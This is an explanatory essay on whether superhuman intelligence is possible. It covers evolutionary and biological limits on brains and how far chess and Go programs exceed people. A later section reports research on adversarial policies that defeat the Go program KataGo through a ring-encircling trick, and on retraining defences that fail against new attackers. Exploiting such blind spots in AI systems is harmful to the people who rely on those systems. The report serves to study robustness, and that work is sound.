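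From these trends Hofman infers that processing capacity would peak at a brain volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres and then decline. He also cites a 1995 model in which the human brain is only 20% to 30% below the best that neurons can do. This is perhaps the best biological evidence that humans are near a limit. But Hofman locates the peak at the size where the parts of the brain outside the cortex would stop growing, which is an indirect measure of intelligence. He also extends the trends to brains more than twice as large as any living primate's and assumes that their basic design stays the same.

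Even if Hofman is right, the result doesn't help the argument from nature much. It would mean that evolution had almost no chance of producing a vastly superhuman mind from a primate brain, so $q$ would be close to zero for any mind that primate brains cannot support. The absence of these minds would then be no evidence about machines, whose signals travel up to a few million times faster. A sceptic who wants to use their absence as evidence has to argue that evolution could have produced much more intelligent minds if such minds were possible.

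Most animals were also poor starting points. According to Herculano-Houzel, a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large, because the neurons get bigger too. A primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times as large. By the rodent rule, a brain as heavy as ours would have about 12 billion neurons, and one with our 86 billion would weigh nearly 30 kilograms. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human number, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, perhaps because of specialized senses and movements. That leaves about 6 billion for the rest of the brain, while people have around 17 billion in the cortex alone. Counts by other researchers suggest that some dolphins have more neurons in the cortex than people do, so the number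 of cortical neurons cannot fully explain human intelligence either.

Evolution was also limited in the materials it could use. Bostrom and colleagues think it probably could not have produced high-performance silicon chips, however useful they might have been to an animal. They add that such a limit explains a weakness in brains only if evolution also had no other way to get the effect of the missing material. Slow calculation meets this condition fairly well, since no known nerve fibre comes close to the speed of a wire. Poor memory for numbers may not meet it, because brains store a great deal of other information, and evolution could probably have produced a better memory for numbers if our ancestors had needed one.

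The appendix is one proposed example of a local optimum. It easily becomes infected, and before surgery was available the infection often killed people. But a smaller appendix gets infected more often, so natural selection may be unable to remove it by shrinking it gradually. Brains may contain similar traps. An engineer can make several changes at once, even if the design would not work with only some of them in place.

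Harmful mutations also keep every brain below the best that its own design allows. Scott Alexander's blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* quotes this point from Katja Grace of AI Impacts. New mutations damage genes in every generation, while natural selection removes the damaged copies only gradually. In the simplest models, the share of damaged copies settles at about

$$f \approx \frac{u}{s}$$

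where $u$ is the chance that a working copy becomes damaged in one generation and $s$ is the fraction by which one damaged copy reduces its carrier's number of offspring. If $u$ is 1 in 100,000 and $s$ is 0.1%, about 1% of copies are damaged. If 5,000 such genes affected the brain, the average person would carry about 100 damaged copies, since everyone has two copies of each gene.

This makes it likely that people could be more intelligent than anyone alive without any new design. It is weaker evidence that intelligence could go further than that. As Grace points out, breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part would make it better. Much of the variation in intelligence among people may come from the equivalent of broken parts.

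### What natural selection rewards

Greater intelligence is useful to an animal only if it leads to more surviving offspring. *A model for brain life history evolution* presents a mathematical model of individuals that get food with no help except from their mothers. Larger brains were advantageous when success at getting food rose steeply with skill, when the environment was difficult enough to demand high skill, and when the brain needed a lot of energy to maintain the necessary skills. In this setting, the model produced brains and bodies about the size of those of ancient humans. Where these conditions don't hold, natural selection favors a smaller brain. *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*, two fairly recent human species, had less than half our brain mass.

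Arold goes further and argues that natural selection usually doesn't preserve human-like intelligence even when it begins to develop. Complex traits such as echolocation and flight evolved repeatedly, and the genetic changes behind the human brain seem fairly ordinary. In mice, giving a single gene, *Pax6*, a human-like pattern of activity produced a primate-like increase in the cells that make neurons. Arold suggests that the emotional and social complexity that comes with high intelligence tends to harm the animals that have it. If so, evolution was unlikely to produce anything more intelligent than us, and $q$ is low. But Arold argues mainly by ruling out other explanations, and concedes that nobody can calculate how likely one species is to acquire all the necessary traits together.

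Improving one ability can also make a mind worse overall. Psychologists often find that people perform best with a moderate amount of some trait. Persistence is one example. Suppose a forager who spends $t$ minutes at a bush picks a share $1-e^{-0.6t}$ of its berries, and the walk to the next bush takes five minutes. Counting the walk, leaving after one minute brings in 7.5% of a bush's berries per minute. Leaving after three minutes brings in 10.4%, and staying for ten brings in only 6.7%. A drug that increased persistence would help a forager who leaves too early and harm one who already leaves at the right time. Some studies of stimulants have found this pattern, with benefits for people who start with low scores and little or no benefit for those who start with high ones.

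Other trade-offs are between abilities. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man with an apparently unlimited memory who found faces hard to recognize, because he noticed every change of expression. Someone who remembers every detail may find it harder to see what different cases have in common.

These examples give good reason to doubt that evolution left simple improvements unused. They are weaker evidence of a general limit, because they concern persistence, which is a setting rather than an ability. Greater ability, such as picking berries twice as fast, would help a forager at every bush, however long they stayed.

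### Which of these limits apply to machines

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, the blogger Kaura's reply to Kelly and Hoel, argues that most limits on human thought come from biology. Kaura lists energy, heat, the size of the birth canal and the size of neurons, which would misfire at random if they were much smaller.

| Limit on brains | Does it apply to machines? |
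|---|---|
| Food | Only as the cost of electricity, and a machine can use millions of times a brain's power |
| Birth and childhood | No, although training a large model takes months, after which copying it is quick |
| Slow nerve signals | Much less, because electronic signals are far faster |
| Number of connections | Yes, since connecting every part to every other is also impractical on a chip |
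| Harmful mutations | No, because computers can check their copies, although programs have errors of their own |
| Every step must be an improvement | No, although engineers also tend to start from existing designs |
| When to stop one task and start another | Yes, for anything with limited time |
| Trade-offs between abilities | Partly |

The last row is the most disputed, because Hoel's case against superintelligence depends on it. Kaura replies that people who are strong in one mental ability tend to be strong in others, which would be surprising if improving one generally harmed the rest. A reader of Hoel's essay also noted that software, unlike a person with too detailed a memory, can change its trade-offs from one task to the next. Both points are reasonable, but the correlation between abilities could partly reflect harmful mutations that damage many of them at once. It would then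 be weak evidence about what happens when every ability is already very high.

### Whether people are at a biological peak

Animals have existed for more than 500 million years, but our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only six or seven million years ago. By 2.5 million years ago, our ancestors' brains were still about the size of a chimpanzee's, and they have tripled since. This was fast by evolutionary standards, and it would be a coincidence if such a recent change had stopped at the highest level that biology allows.

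A calculation gives some idea of how short the time was. If a gene variant increases its carriers' number of offspring by a fraction $s$, then the number of generations it needs to spread from a share $x_0$ of the population to a share $x_1$ is roughly

$$t = \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{x_1(1-x_0)}{x_0(1-x_1)}$$

In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, a genetic variant with a 0.1% advantage takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. At 25 years per generation, that is 230,000 years. Only about 28 such changes could have happened one after another since the human lineage split from that of chimpanzees, though many can spread at once.

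The sceptic can reasonably reply that the growth seems to have stopped. Herculano-Houzel estimates that Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*, an earlier human species, had 76 to 90 billion neurons, which is within the modern range. Brain size has therefore changed little for several hundred thousand years. That suggests some kind of balance, but it could be the point at which the benefits of a larger brain no longer outweighed its drawbacks in the wild. The brain's organization could also have kept changing after its size stopped changing.

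In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives another reason to think that humans are not at the peak of intelligence. If intelligence increases slowly over evolutionary time, the first species to build a civilization will be barely clever enough to do it. Civilization then develops much too fast for evolution to keep up. Farming began about 12,000 years, or 480 generations, ago. In that time, a rare genetic variant with a 0.1% reproductive advantage would have become only about 1.6 times as common. So Bostrom suspects that we are close to the least intelligent species that could have built a civilization.

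This is a persuasive argument that we are near the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilization. However, humans with brains like ours lived for a couple of hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, so a stable climate or the slow growth of culture may have mattered more than a final increase in intelligence. The argument also doesn't show how far the minimum is from the maximum. If brains that can build a civilization span only a narrow range of intelligence, a species at the bottom of that range is also near the top.

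### A hundred standard deviations

The physicist Stephen Hsu has tried to estimate how much intelligence human biology could allow. Thousands of gene variants each seem to raise or lower intelligence very slightly, and nobody has all the helpful ones. Hsu calculates that a person who had them all might be about 100 standard deviations above average. A standard deviation measures how widely people are spread around the average, and is 15 points on IQ tests.

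A simple model shows where a number like this comes from. Suppose there are 10,000 variants with equal effects, and each person has an even chance of getting the helpful form of each one. The average person has 5,000 helpful forms, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{10{,}000}}{2} = 50$$

Someone with all 10,000 helpful forms would have 5,000 more than average, which is 100 standard deviations. If genes account for half of the variation in IQ, a genetic standard deviation is about 10.6 points, so this person's IQ would be about 1,160. Alexander puts it at about 1,000. The chance of being born with all the helpful forms is one in $2^{10{,}000}$, so such a person will never be born by luck. Natural selection would have to make each helpful form common over many generations.

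Alexander writes that the result sounds absurd, like a food supplement that makes people five light years tall. Height is a useful comparison because it is also influenced by thousands of genetic variants with small effects. Its standard deviation among men is about 7 centimetres, so a man 100 standard deviations above average would be nearly nine metres tall, five times the normal height. With the same proportions, he would weigh 125 times as much, but the cross-sectional area of his bones would be only 25 times as large. His bones would bear five times the normal pressure, and he probably couldn't stand up.

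The main objection is that small effects may stop adding up long before all the variants are combined. Researchers measure each variant's effect in people with an ordinary mixture of the others, but thousands of changes together could interfere with one another. Some variants may help the brain but harm the body, and others may be correlated with intelligence without causing it. An IQ of 1,000 also has no clear meaning, because IQ describes how someone compares with other people, and there is nobody to compare them with at that level.

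Animal breeding shows that small effects can still add up to large changes. At eight weeks, a typical meat chicken from 2005 weighed more than four times as much as one from a 1957 breed raised on the same feed. The modern chickens also suffer from leg and heart problems, so breeding has involved trade-offs. Even a tenth of Hsu's gain would be about 100 IQ points, which would probably put a person above anyone who has ever lived. This supports the view that humans are not at a biological peak, but it is not good evidence that minds could be as far beyond us as we are beyond other animals.

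Alexander also speculates that humans may already be that far above chimpanzees. On this view, evolution increased intelligence enormously in a few million years, much as it turned a land animal into whales once great size became useful. Intelligence would then be easy to scale up past some threshold.

### Flight, sight and other analogies

People who expect superintelligence often compare brains with muscles and wings. A cheetah can run at about 30 metres per second, a jet can fly at 900, and NASA's Parker Solar Probe has reached about 190,000. Animals evolved for hundreds of millions of years without becoming as fast as a jet, but anyone who had concluded from this that machines couldn't be that fast either would have been wrong.

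Other comparisons support the sceptic. A rod cell in the human eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light, so evolution can get very close to a physical limit. If thinking is more like detecting light than like running, brains might be close to their limit too.

Detecting light is an old problem that matters to a vast number of species, and the solution is a small molecular part that evolution could improve in tiny steps. Abstract reasoning is recent, matters to very few species and depends on how billions of cells work together, so it looks more like a trait that evolution has not finished improving.

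Even if neurons were the best possible components for thinking, a larger or better arrangement of components might still think far better than a brain. Similarly, the finest detail an eye can see depends on the width of its pupil, which is a few millimetres. A telescope with a ten-metre mirror detects the same photons, but it can in principle see details about 2,000 times finer than an eye with a five-millimetre pupil. Hofman's argument about wiring is a reason to doubt that a far better arrangement for thinking could use neurons.

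### Groups of people and evolution itself

The argument from nature starts from the premise that no known creature is vastly more intelligent than a human. One reply is that human societies are vastly more intelligent than any individual. An industrial society builds thousands of jet engines, though no individual could design and build one from raw ore. In Bostrom's terms, humanity may already be a collective superintelligence compared with one person.

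Kaura uses this idea against Hoel's claim that no organism can do well everywhere. Individual humans are fairly helpless, but together people live on almost all of the Earth's land and can drive out nearly any competitor. Kaura adds that human groups combine minds very inefficiently, because each member has to learn much the same things as the others and because speech, as MIRI also noted, is a slow way to communicate.

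Collectives are a natural example of performance far above the individual level. They don't settle whether a single mind could understand things that no person can, since someone has to be able to understand each idea a society uses, or each part of it. People who worry about superintelligence also usually have in mind a system that could outperform all of humanity, and a human society cannot be an example of that.

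Judged only by its results, evolution is superhuman at designing organisms. Bostrom and Sandberg compare it to "a surpassingly great engineer" because it produced brains, immune systems and eyes that no human engineer can match. But it has no goals or plans, works by trial and error in which most designs die, and took billions of years. Few people would call it a mind, and Bostrom and Sandberg value the comparison mainly for the ways it fails.

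Evolution, a process with no understanding, produced human intelligence by keeping small changes that worked. It is therefore hard to believe that human-level intelligence is beyond engineers, who can also plan ahead and borrow ideas from the human brain, though this doesn't show that they could go much further.

### The silence of the sky

A sceptic can also point out that our galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, many of them older than the Sun. If vastly superhuman minds are possible, some civilization elsewhere might have built one long ago. It could have spread between the stars or built structures large enough for us to see, but astronomers have found no sign of either.

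This would be strong evidence if we knew that civilizations were common. We don't, and the silence is evidence that they are rare. Suppose the expected number of civilizations close enough and old enough for us to notice is either about 100 or about 0.01, with equal probability, and that half of all civilizations become visible if superhuman minds are possible, but only a tenth do if such minds are impossible. If civilizations are independent of one another, the chance of seeing none is as follows.

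| | Superhuman minds possible | Superhuman minds impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Civilizations common | $e^{-50}$, effectively zero | $e^{-10}$, about 1 in 22,000 |
| Civilizations rare | 99.5% | 99.9% |

If all four cases start out equally likely, the silence reduces the probability that civilizations are common from 50% to about 1 in 44,000, but it reduces the probability that superhuman minds are possible only from 50% to 49.9%.

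Someone certain that civilizations are common would have to draw a different conclusion, but they would also have to explain why none of those civilizations became visible through ordinary human-level engineering, even with millions of years to do so. They might say that interstellar travel is impractical or that advanced civilizations prefer to stay at home, but either explanation could apply equally to a superintelligence.

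## How far game-playing systems exceed people

Programs that beat every human at chess and Go are the standard counterexample to the argument from nature. But the sceptic doubts that intelligence could *vastly* exceed ours, so the size of the programs' lead matters too. It can be measured in several ways, which give very different impressions.

### How AlphaZero works

Older chess programs, including Deep Blue and the early versions of Stockfish, judged positions with formulas that strong players and programmers had written and tuned, covering such things as the value of a bishop or the safety of a king. AlphaZero starts with only the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, describe a neural network that takes a board position $s$ and returns two things:

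$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_{\theta}(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ gives each possible move a probability, higher for moves that look promising. $v$ is a forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable settings.

Before each move, AlphaZero uses the network to guide a search. It runs many simulations, each of which follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. At every step it favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not tried often. In simplified form, it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

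$$Q(a) + k\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average forecast after that move, $P(a)$ is the network's probability for it, $n(a)$ is how often the search has tried it, $N$ is the number of simulations so far, and $k$ sets how adventurous the search is.

Suppose $k$ is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. It has tried move A 80 times, with an average forecast of 0.10, and move B 5 times, with an average of 0.20. The network gave A a probability of 60% and B a probability of 10%. A's total is about 0.17 and B's is about 0.37, so the search tries B next. When time runs out, AlphaZero normally plays the move it has tried most.

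To learn, it plays against itself, at first almost at random. After the games, training adjusts the network's settings to reduce the quantity

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes bad forecasts. If the network predicted 0.3 and the game was lost ($z$ = −1), the penalty is 1.69. The second term penalizes low probabilities for moves that received many of the search's simulations, with $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ recording how the simulations were divided among the moves. The third keeps the network's settings from growing too large. A search usually finds better moves than the network suggests on its own, so the network gradually learns to suggest those moves without searching. Later searches then start from better suggestions.

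### The results of the 2018 paper

Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and network design for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate copy for each game. The shogi copy played against Elmo, the world champion program.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | About 9 hours | About 12 hours | About 13 days |
| First milestone | Overtook Stockfish after 4 hours | Overtook Elmo after 2 hours | Overtook the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after 30 hours |
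| Final opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero |
| Result | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | Won 91.2% of games | Won 61% of games |

AlphaZero's training times were short, but it practiced an enormous amount. It used 5,000 specialized chips to play its training games, so nine hours of chess would have taken a single chip about five years. Scientific American put the number of games it played against itself at around 60 million. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 16,000 years to play that many. On Chollet's definition of intelligence, that much experience counts heavily against AlphaZero.

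An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), reported that AlphaZero won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the rest. Each program had one minute per move, and some chess programmers objected that the conditions handicapped Stockfish. The 1,000-game match used more normal conditions, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had as many processor cores as in the computer championship it had won. AlphaZero also won further matches against a newer Stockfish and a version with a library of prepared openings. It still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

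AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 60 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero compensated by using its network to concentrate on the most promising lines, which they consider arguably a more humanlike way to search. But 60,000 positions per second is still far more than any person could examine. AlphaZero's lead over people therefore comes at least partly from speed, and doesn't show that its network judges a single position better than a grandmaster does.

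*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing AI, calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a program can be both general and strong. "General" means that one learning method worked for three board games, though the copy that learned chess could not play Go. DeepMind later adapted the method to some problems in mathematics and computing.

### Matches against people

AlphaZero's published chess results are all against other programs, so its lead over people is an inference. The inference is safe because much weaker programs had already beaten the best humans. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with two wins, three draws and a loss. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik by four points to two. Top players then largely stopped playing engines on equal terms, and Stockfish has improved greatly since.

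The evidence from Go is more direct. According to *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, the best program in 1997 beat an 11-year-old only by starting with 11 extra stones on the board. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. A later version won 60 fast online games in a row against leading professionals, and in May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

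AlphaGo Zero won all 100 of its games against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol, and AlphaZero beat AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero would therefore very likely beat any professional, but these results don't show precisely how large its advantage would be. Sixty wins in sixty games, for instance, would be unsurprising from a program that wins 99% of the time or from one that wins 99.99% of the time.

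### What a rating gap means

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If two players have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the first player's expected score per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0. A lead of 400 rating points gives an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-1})$, or about 0.91, which is equivalent to odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 800 points gives $1/(1+10^{-2})$, or about 0.99, which is equivalent to odds of 100 to 1.

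| Elo lead | Odds | Expected score | Points lost per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 500 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.909 | 91 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.990 | 10 |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 | 1 |

According to Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, a beginner might have a chess rating of about 1000 and a strong club player 1800, while Kasparov had 2795 when he lost to Deep Blue. In December 2026, the Bulgarian sports site Sportal.bg reported that Magnus Carlsen led the world rankings with 2804 and was the only player above 2800.

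AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 155 wins and 6 losses, but the other games were draws, so its score was 57.45%. By the formula, that corresponds to a lead of only about 52 Elo points. In shogi, where draws are rare, winning 91.2% of games corresponds to a lead of about 400 points. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in high-level chess.

Conventional engines soon overtook the AlphaZero of 2018. Stockfish's developers described version 11, released in January 2020, as 150 Elo points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero. Later that year they added a small neural network to evaluate positions, which Stockfish now combines with a very fast search. Stockfish 18 came out in January 2026. By early September, testers were running Stockfish 19, which the developers measured as up to 44 points stronger.

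Subtracting Carlsen's rating from Stockfish's does not reliably measure the gap between them, because Elo ratings only describe differences within a group of players who play one another, and people and engines now rarely meet on equal terms. Adding 500 points to every engine's rating would change none of the predictions about games between engines. Computer Chess Index (2026) gives Stockfish 18 ratings of 3553, 3627 and 3665, depending on how much time the programs have. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Banks reports ratings of 3829 and 4093 for the same version in two variants of chess with shuffled starting positions.

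The gap between Carlsen's rating and the lowest of these numbers would imply odds of about 75 to 1 in Stockfish's favour, and the gap to the highest would imply about 1,700 to 1. Neither figure is reliable, and the formula is also doubtful for such large gaps because it assumes that even a hopelessly outclassed player will occasionally score a point.

### Is the lead "orders of magnitude"?

Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. In that measure, the odds between two players are simply the ratio of their strengths:

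$$\frac{S_A}{S_B} = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}$$

If a program gains 50 Elo points every year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against an opponent who never improves grow exponentially. They rise by a third each year and tenfold every eight years. The same chess games can therefore show that programs have improved steadily or exponentially, depending on whether progress is measured in Elo or in odds.

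Whether an engine is "orders of magnitude better than humans" also depends on the measure. An 800-point Elo lead gives it odds of 100 to 1, which is two orders of magnitude, but its expected score of 0.99 is less than twice the 0.5 it would get against an equal. The ratio of the ratings, such as 3600 to 2800, is meaningless because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary.

Chess players can also be compared by how much their moves worsen their position on average. An engine evaluates the position before and after each move and records the loss, often in hundredths of a pawn. Suppose, for illustration, that a grandmaster loses an average of 0.10 pawns per move and an engine loses 0.02. Over 40 moves, the difference of 0.08 pawns per move adds up to 3.2 pawns, roughly the value of a knight. The engine would win nearly every game, although by this measure it is only slightly better at each move.

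Unlike Elo, loss per move has a natural limit of zero, just as Chollet's ball can't get rounder than perfectly round. But the loss is calculated by an engine, so the measure leaves out any mistakes the engine fails to detect. It also depends on the opponent, whose moves help determine how complicated the position is, and it is much easier to play accurately in a quiet position than in a complicated one.

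*We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, a blog post, compares chess with arithmetic. The processor in a cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. The post argues that chess engines are dramatically better than the best players but not "lightyears ahead" in this way. A rough calculation supports this. People are usually estimated to play about 500 rating points better in slow games than in blitz, where they have about a twenty-fifth of the time, which is a gain of roughly 100 points for each doubling. At that rate, a grandmaster could make up an 800-point deficit by thinking 256 times as long, or about 500 hours for a game that normally takes two hours of thought. The gain would probably shrink well before that, and people get tired, but the gap is still far smaller than the one in multiplication.

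### How close engines are to perfect play

The lead in chess may also be limited because engines are running out of room to improve. Most experts believe that a game between two perfect players would end in a draw. If so, no program, however intelligent, could beat an opponent who never made a losing mistake.

Engines already draw most of their games against one another. *STC Rating List November 20, 2025* covers 243,600 fast games between engines, of which 64.5% were draws. In January 2026, Schröder matched a new version of Stockfish with nine other engines (*Diary STC rating list*). Stockfish won 8,937 of the 27,000 games, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358. These figures understate how often top-level chess games are drawn, because testers usually start engine games from openings that favour one side. In correspondence chess, where players can consult engines for days, nearly all games at the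 highest level are drawn.

If a perfect player beat Stockfish in 10 out of 100 games from the normal starting position and drew the other 90, it would score 55%, a lead of only 35 Elo points. Perfect play would improve on Stockfish's results against people even less. If Stockfish already scores 99% against the world champion, perfect play could add at most one percentage point.

On the Computer Chess Index lists, Stockfish gained 470 points between February 2018 and January 2026 in games with little thinking time, but only 268 in games with the most thinking time. Extra time lets even an older version find good moves, so improvements to the program make less difference.

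A draw only shows that neither player made a mistake large enough to lose, and chess players can be quite inaccurate and still draw. Each new version of Stockfish beats the last one from unbalanced openings, so engines have more room to improve at chess than their draws suggest.

The highest possible level of play is known only for games that have been solved. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, is a draw with perfect play. Chess has about 10⁴⁷ positions by the estimate in *Learning to Play*, and shogi has about 10⁷¹. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, but they are far from solving the whole game.

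Marion Tinsley came close to perfect play in checkers, losing fewer than ten serious games in more than forty years. No machine, however intelligent, could have been vastly better than Tinsley because he left almost no room for improvement. A machine's small lead over people can therefore reflect the limits of the game rather than the limits of the machine's ability.

In Go, handicap stones can measure a gap in skill even when one player would win nearly every even game. In January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art beat Ke Jie after giving him a two-stone handicap. Players now often estimate that a top professional would need about three stones to have an even chance against a top program, similar to the handicap a professional might give a strong amateur. Before AlphaGo, professionals commonly guessed that they would need three or four stones against a perfect player. Either today's programs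 are close to perfect or the professionals underestimated how much there was left to learn, and nobody can tell which until programs stop improving or somebody solves the game.

### Playing with fewer pieces

Chess has a similar tradition of "giving odds", in which the stronger player starts without a piece. Such games show how much material the machines' lead is worth. The blogger titotal tried this against Stockfish 14 in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. The Elo formula gave titotal, who was rated about 1100, a chance of about 1 in 1.3 million of winning a normal game.

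| Stockfish played without | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| A queen | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Two bishops | About half the games |
| A rook | 1 win after about 50 games |
| A knight | No wins in a few games |

titotal concludes that enough resources can beat a much greater intelligence, and suggests that people could have such an advantage over a rogue AI if they caught it early. The general point is sound, since some positions are lost however well one plays. The experiment is a poor guide to how much material is enough, though, because Stockfish is not designed for these games. It assumes that its opponent will reply perfectly. When it is a queen down, every move then looks bad, and it has no particular reason to set traps that only a weak player would fall into.

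The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, trained versions of it to give odds. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a person needs nearly the strength of an International Master, the title just below grandmaster, to break even in blitz against the version that starts without its queen. An ordinary amateur like titotal would have little chance in such a game.

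The tournament tested the rook-odds version in slow games, with prize money to make people take them seriously. The humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, in up to 12 games at once. It won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, so it performed as well as a player rated 2321 would with all the pieces. Many of the players were young and improving, so their official ratings may have been too low.

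Leela won by keeping the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something. Every player who beat it at rook odds had an accuracy score of at least 97% on the chess site Lichess, and some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%. In the games Leela won, its opponents' small losses per move added up to the value of a whole rook.

The engines' lead over the best people depends heavily on how long people have to think. Leela played blitz games without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50, and won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, so its lead in blitz is worth more than a rook. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 if it gave up a rook, and about 2600 if it gave up a knight. If that is right, Carlsen would be the favourite with an extra knight, and the engines' lead in slow games is worth less than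 a knight.

The value of a piece also depends on the player's skill. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that a knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to a player around International Master level but perhaps only 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. So resources offset a difference in ability only for someone who knows how to use them. The weaker side also has a better chance in chess than in most real conflicts, because both players see the whole board and neither can hide, recruit allies or invent a new piece. titotal accepts that such possibilities would favour the more intelligent side.

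### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a free Go program that uses AlphaZero's methods with many improvements, and it plays far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to defeat it. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. When they let KataGo examine ten million positions before each move, it still lost 72% of the games.

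Amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo seems to misjudge whether such a ring is safe and doesn't respond until it is too late to save the ring. People can learn this method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without help from a computer during play.

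By the Elo formula, an attacking program that scores 97% against KataGo should be rated about 600 points above it. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. No single set of ratings can describe all three results. Elo ratings summarize how a program does against typical opponents, so they can miss a serious weakness that hardly anyone has tried to exploit.

KataGo's developers responded by training the program on positions with such rings. In a 2024 study, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others. Each stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91% of games against the retrained KataGo. They won 81% against a version that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and 78% against a program with a different type of neural network. Most of the successful attacks used variations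 of the same ring.

KataGo is a clear case of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence. It remains far better than people at ordinary Go, but the attacks show that a system with a huge average lead, built up over millions of games of self-play, can still make a mistake that a competent amateur would not. Anyone who infers from such a lead that a machine would be unbeatable in a real conflict is assuming that it has no similar weaknesses, or that its opponents would not find them.

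### How wide the human range is

Like Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky argues that the difference between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with that between a mouse and a chimpanzee. An AI that reached the level of an average person might therefore pass Einstein almost immediately. If people differ so little, a lead over the best human would also be less impressive, since the best human would be only slightly above everyone else.

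The history of game-playing programs suggests that the range of human ability is not very narrow. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, found that chess programs took about four decades to get from beginner level to beating Kasparov. Backgammon programs took about two decades. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 49 years for chess, and its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30 years for Go. If the human range were very narrow, steadily improving programs should have crossed it much faster.

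This is consistent with AlphaZero going from random moves to beating Stockfish in four hours. Those hours were the training time of one finished design, while Grace measured how long researchers took to find better designs and build faster computers. Forecasts of AI progress depend mainly on how long that research and engineering takes.

Part of the delay was due to hardware. Grace estimates that chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of computing power. If computing power doubled every two years, it would double about 24 times in 49 years, adding 700 to 1,500 points. The human range is roughly 2,100 points, from about 800 for a beginner to Carlsen's record of 2882, so the rest must have come from better software. Grace suggests, from a very rough calculation based on differences in brain size and intelligence, that doubling the size of a human brain might add about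 300 points. An AI that worked more like a brain could therefore cross the human range faster than chess programs did.

Yudkowsky's claim is about brains, while Grace's chess ratings also reflect years of practice. A reader of Grace's article observed that the gap between a beginner and a champion could come mostly from training, in which case it would be weak evidence of how much people differ in general intelligence. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* suggests that people who are bad at chess may be using very little of their brain's power to play it. It compares them to a child whose expensive computer is locked so that it runs only the building game Minecraft, and who has to make a slow calculator out of Minecraft blocks.

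According to the post, this probably doesn't explain everything, because progress in self-driving cars had also stalled between the worst and the best human drivers, even though driving relies on abilities that brains evolved to have. It adds that a program can spend years in the human range because it is superhuman at some parts of a task and poor at others. After Deep Blue's victory, people could still exploit weaknesses in chess programs, and teams of humans and computers could beat either alone.

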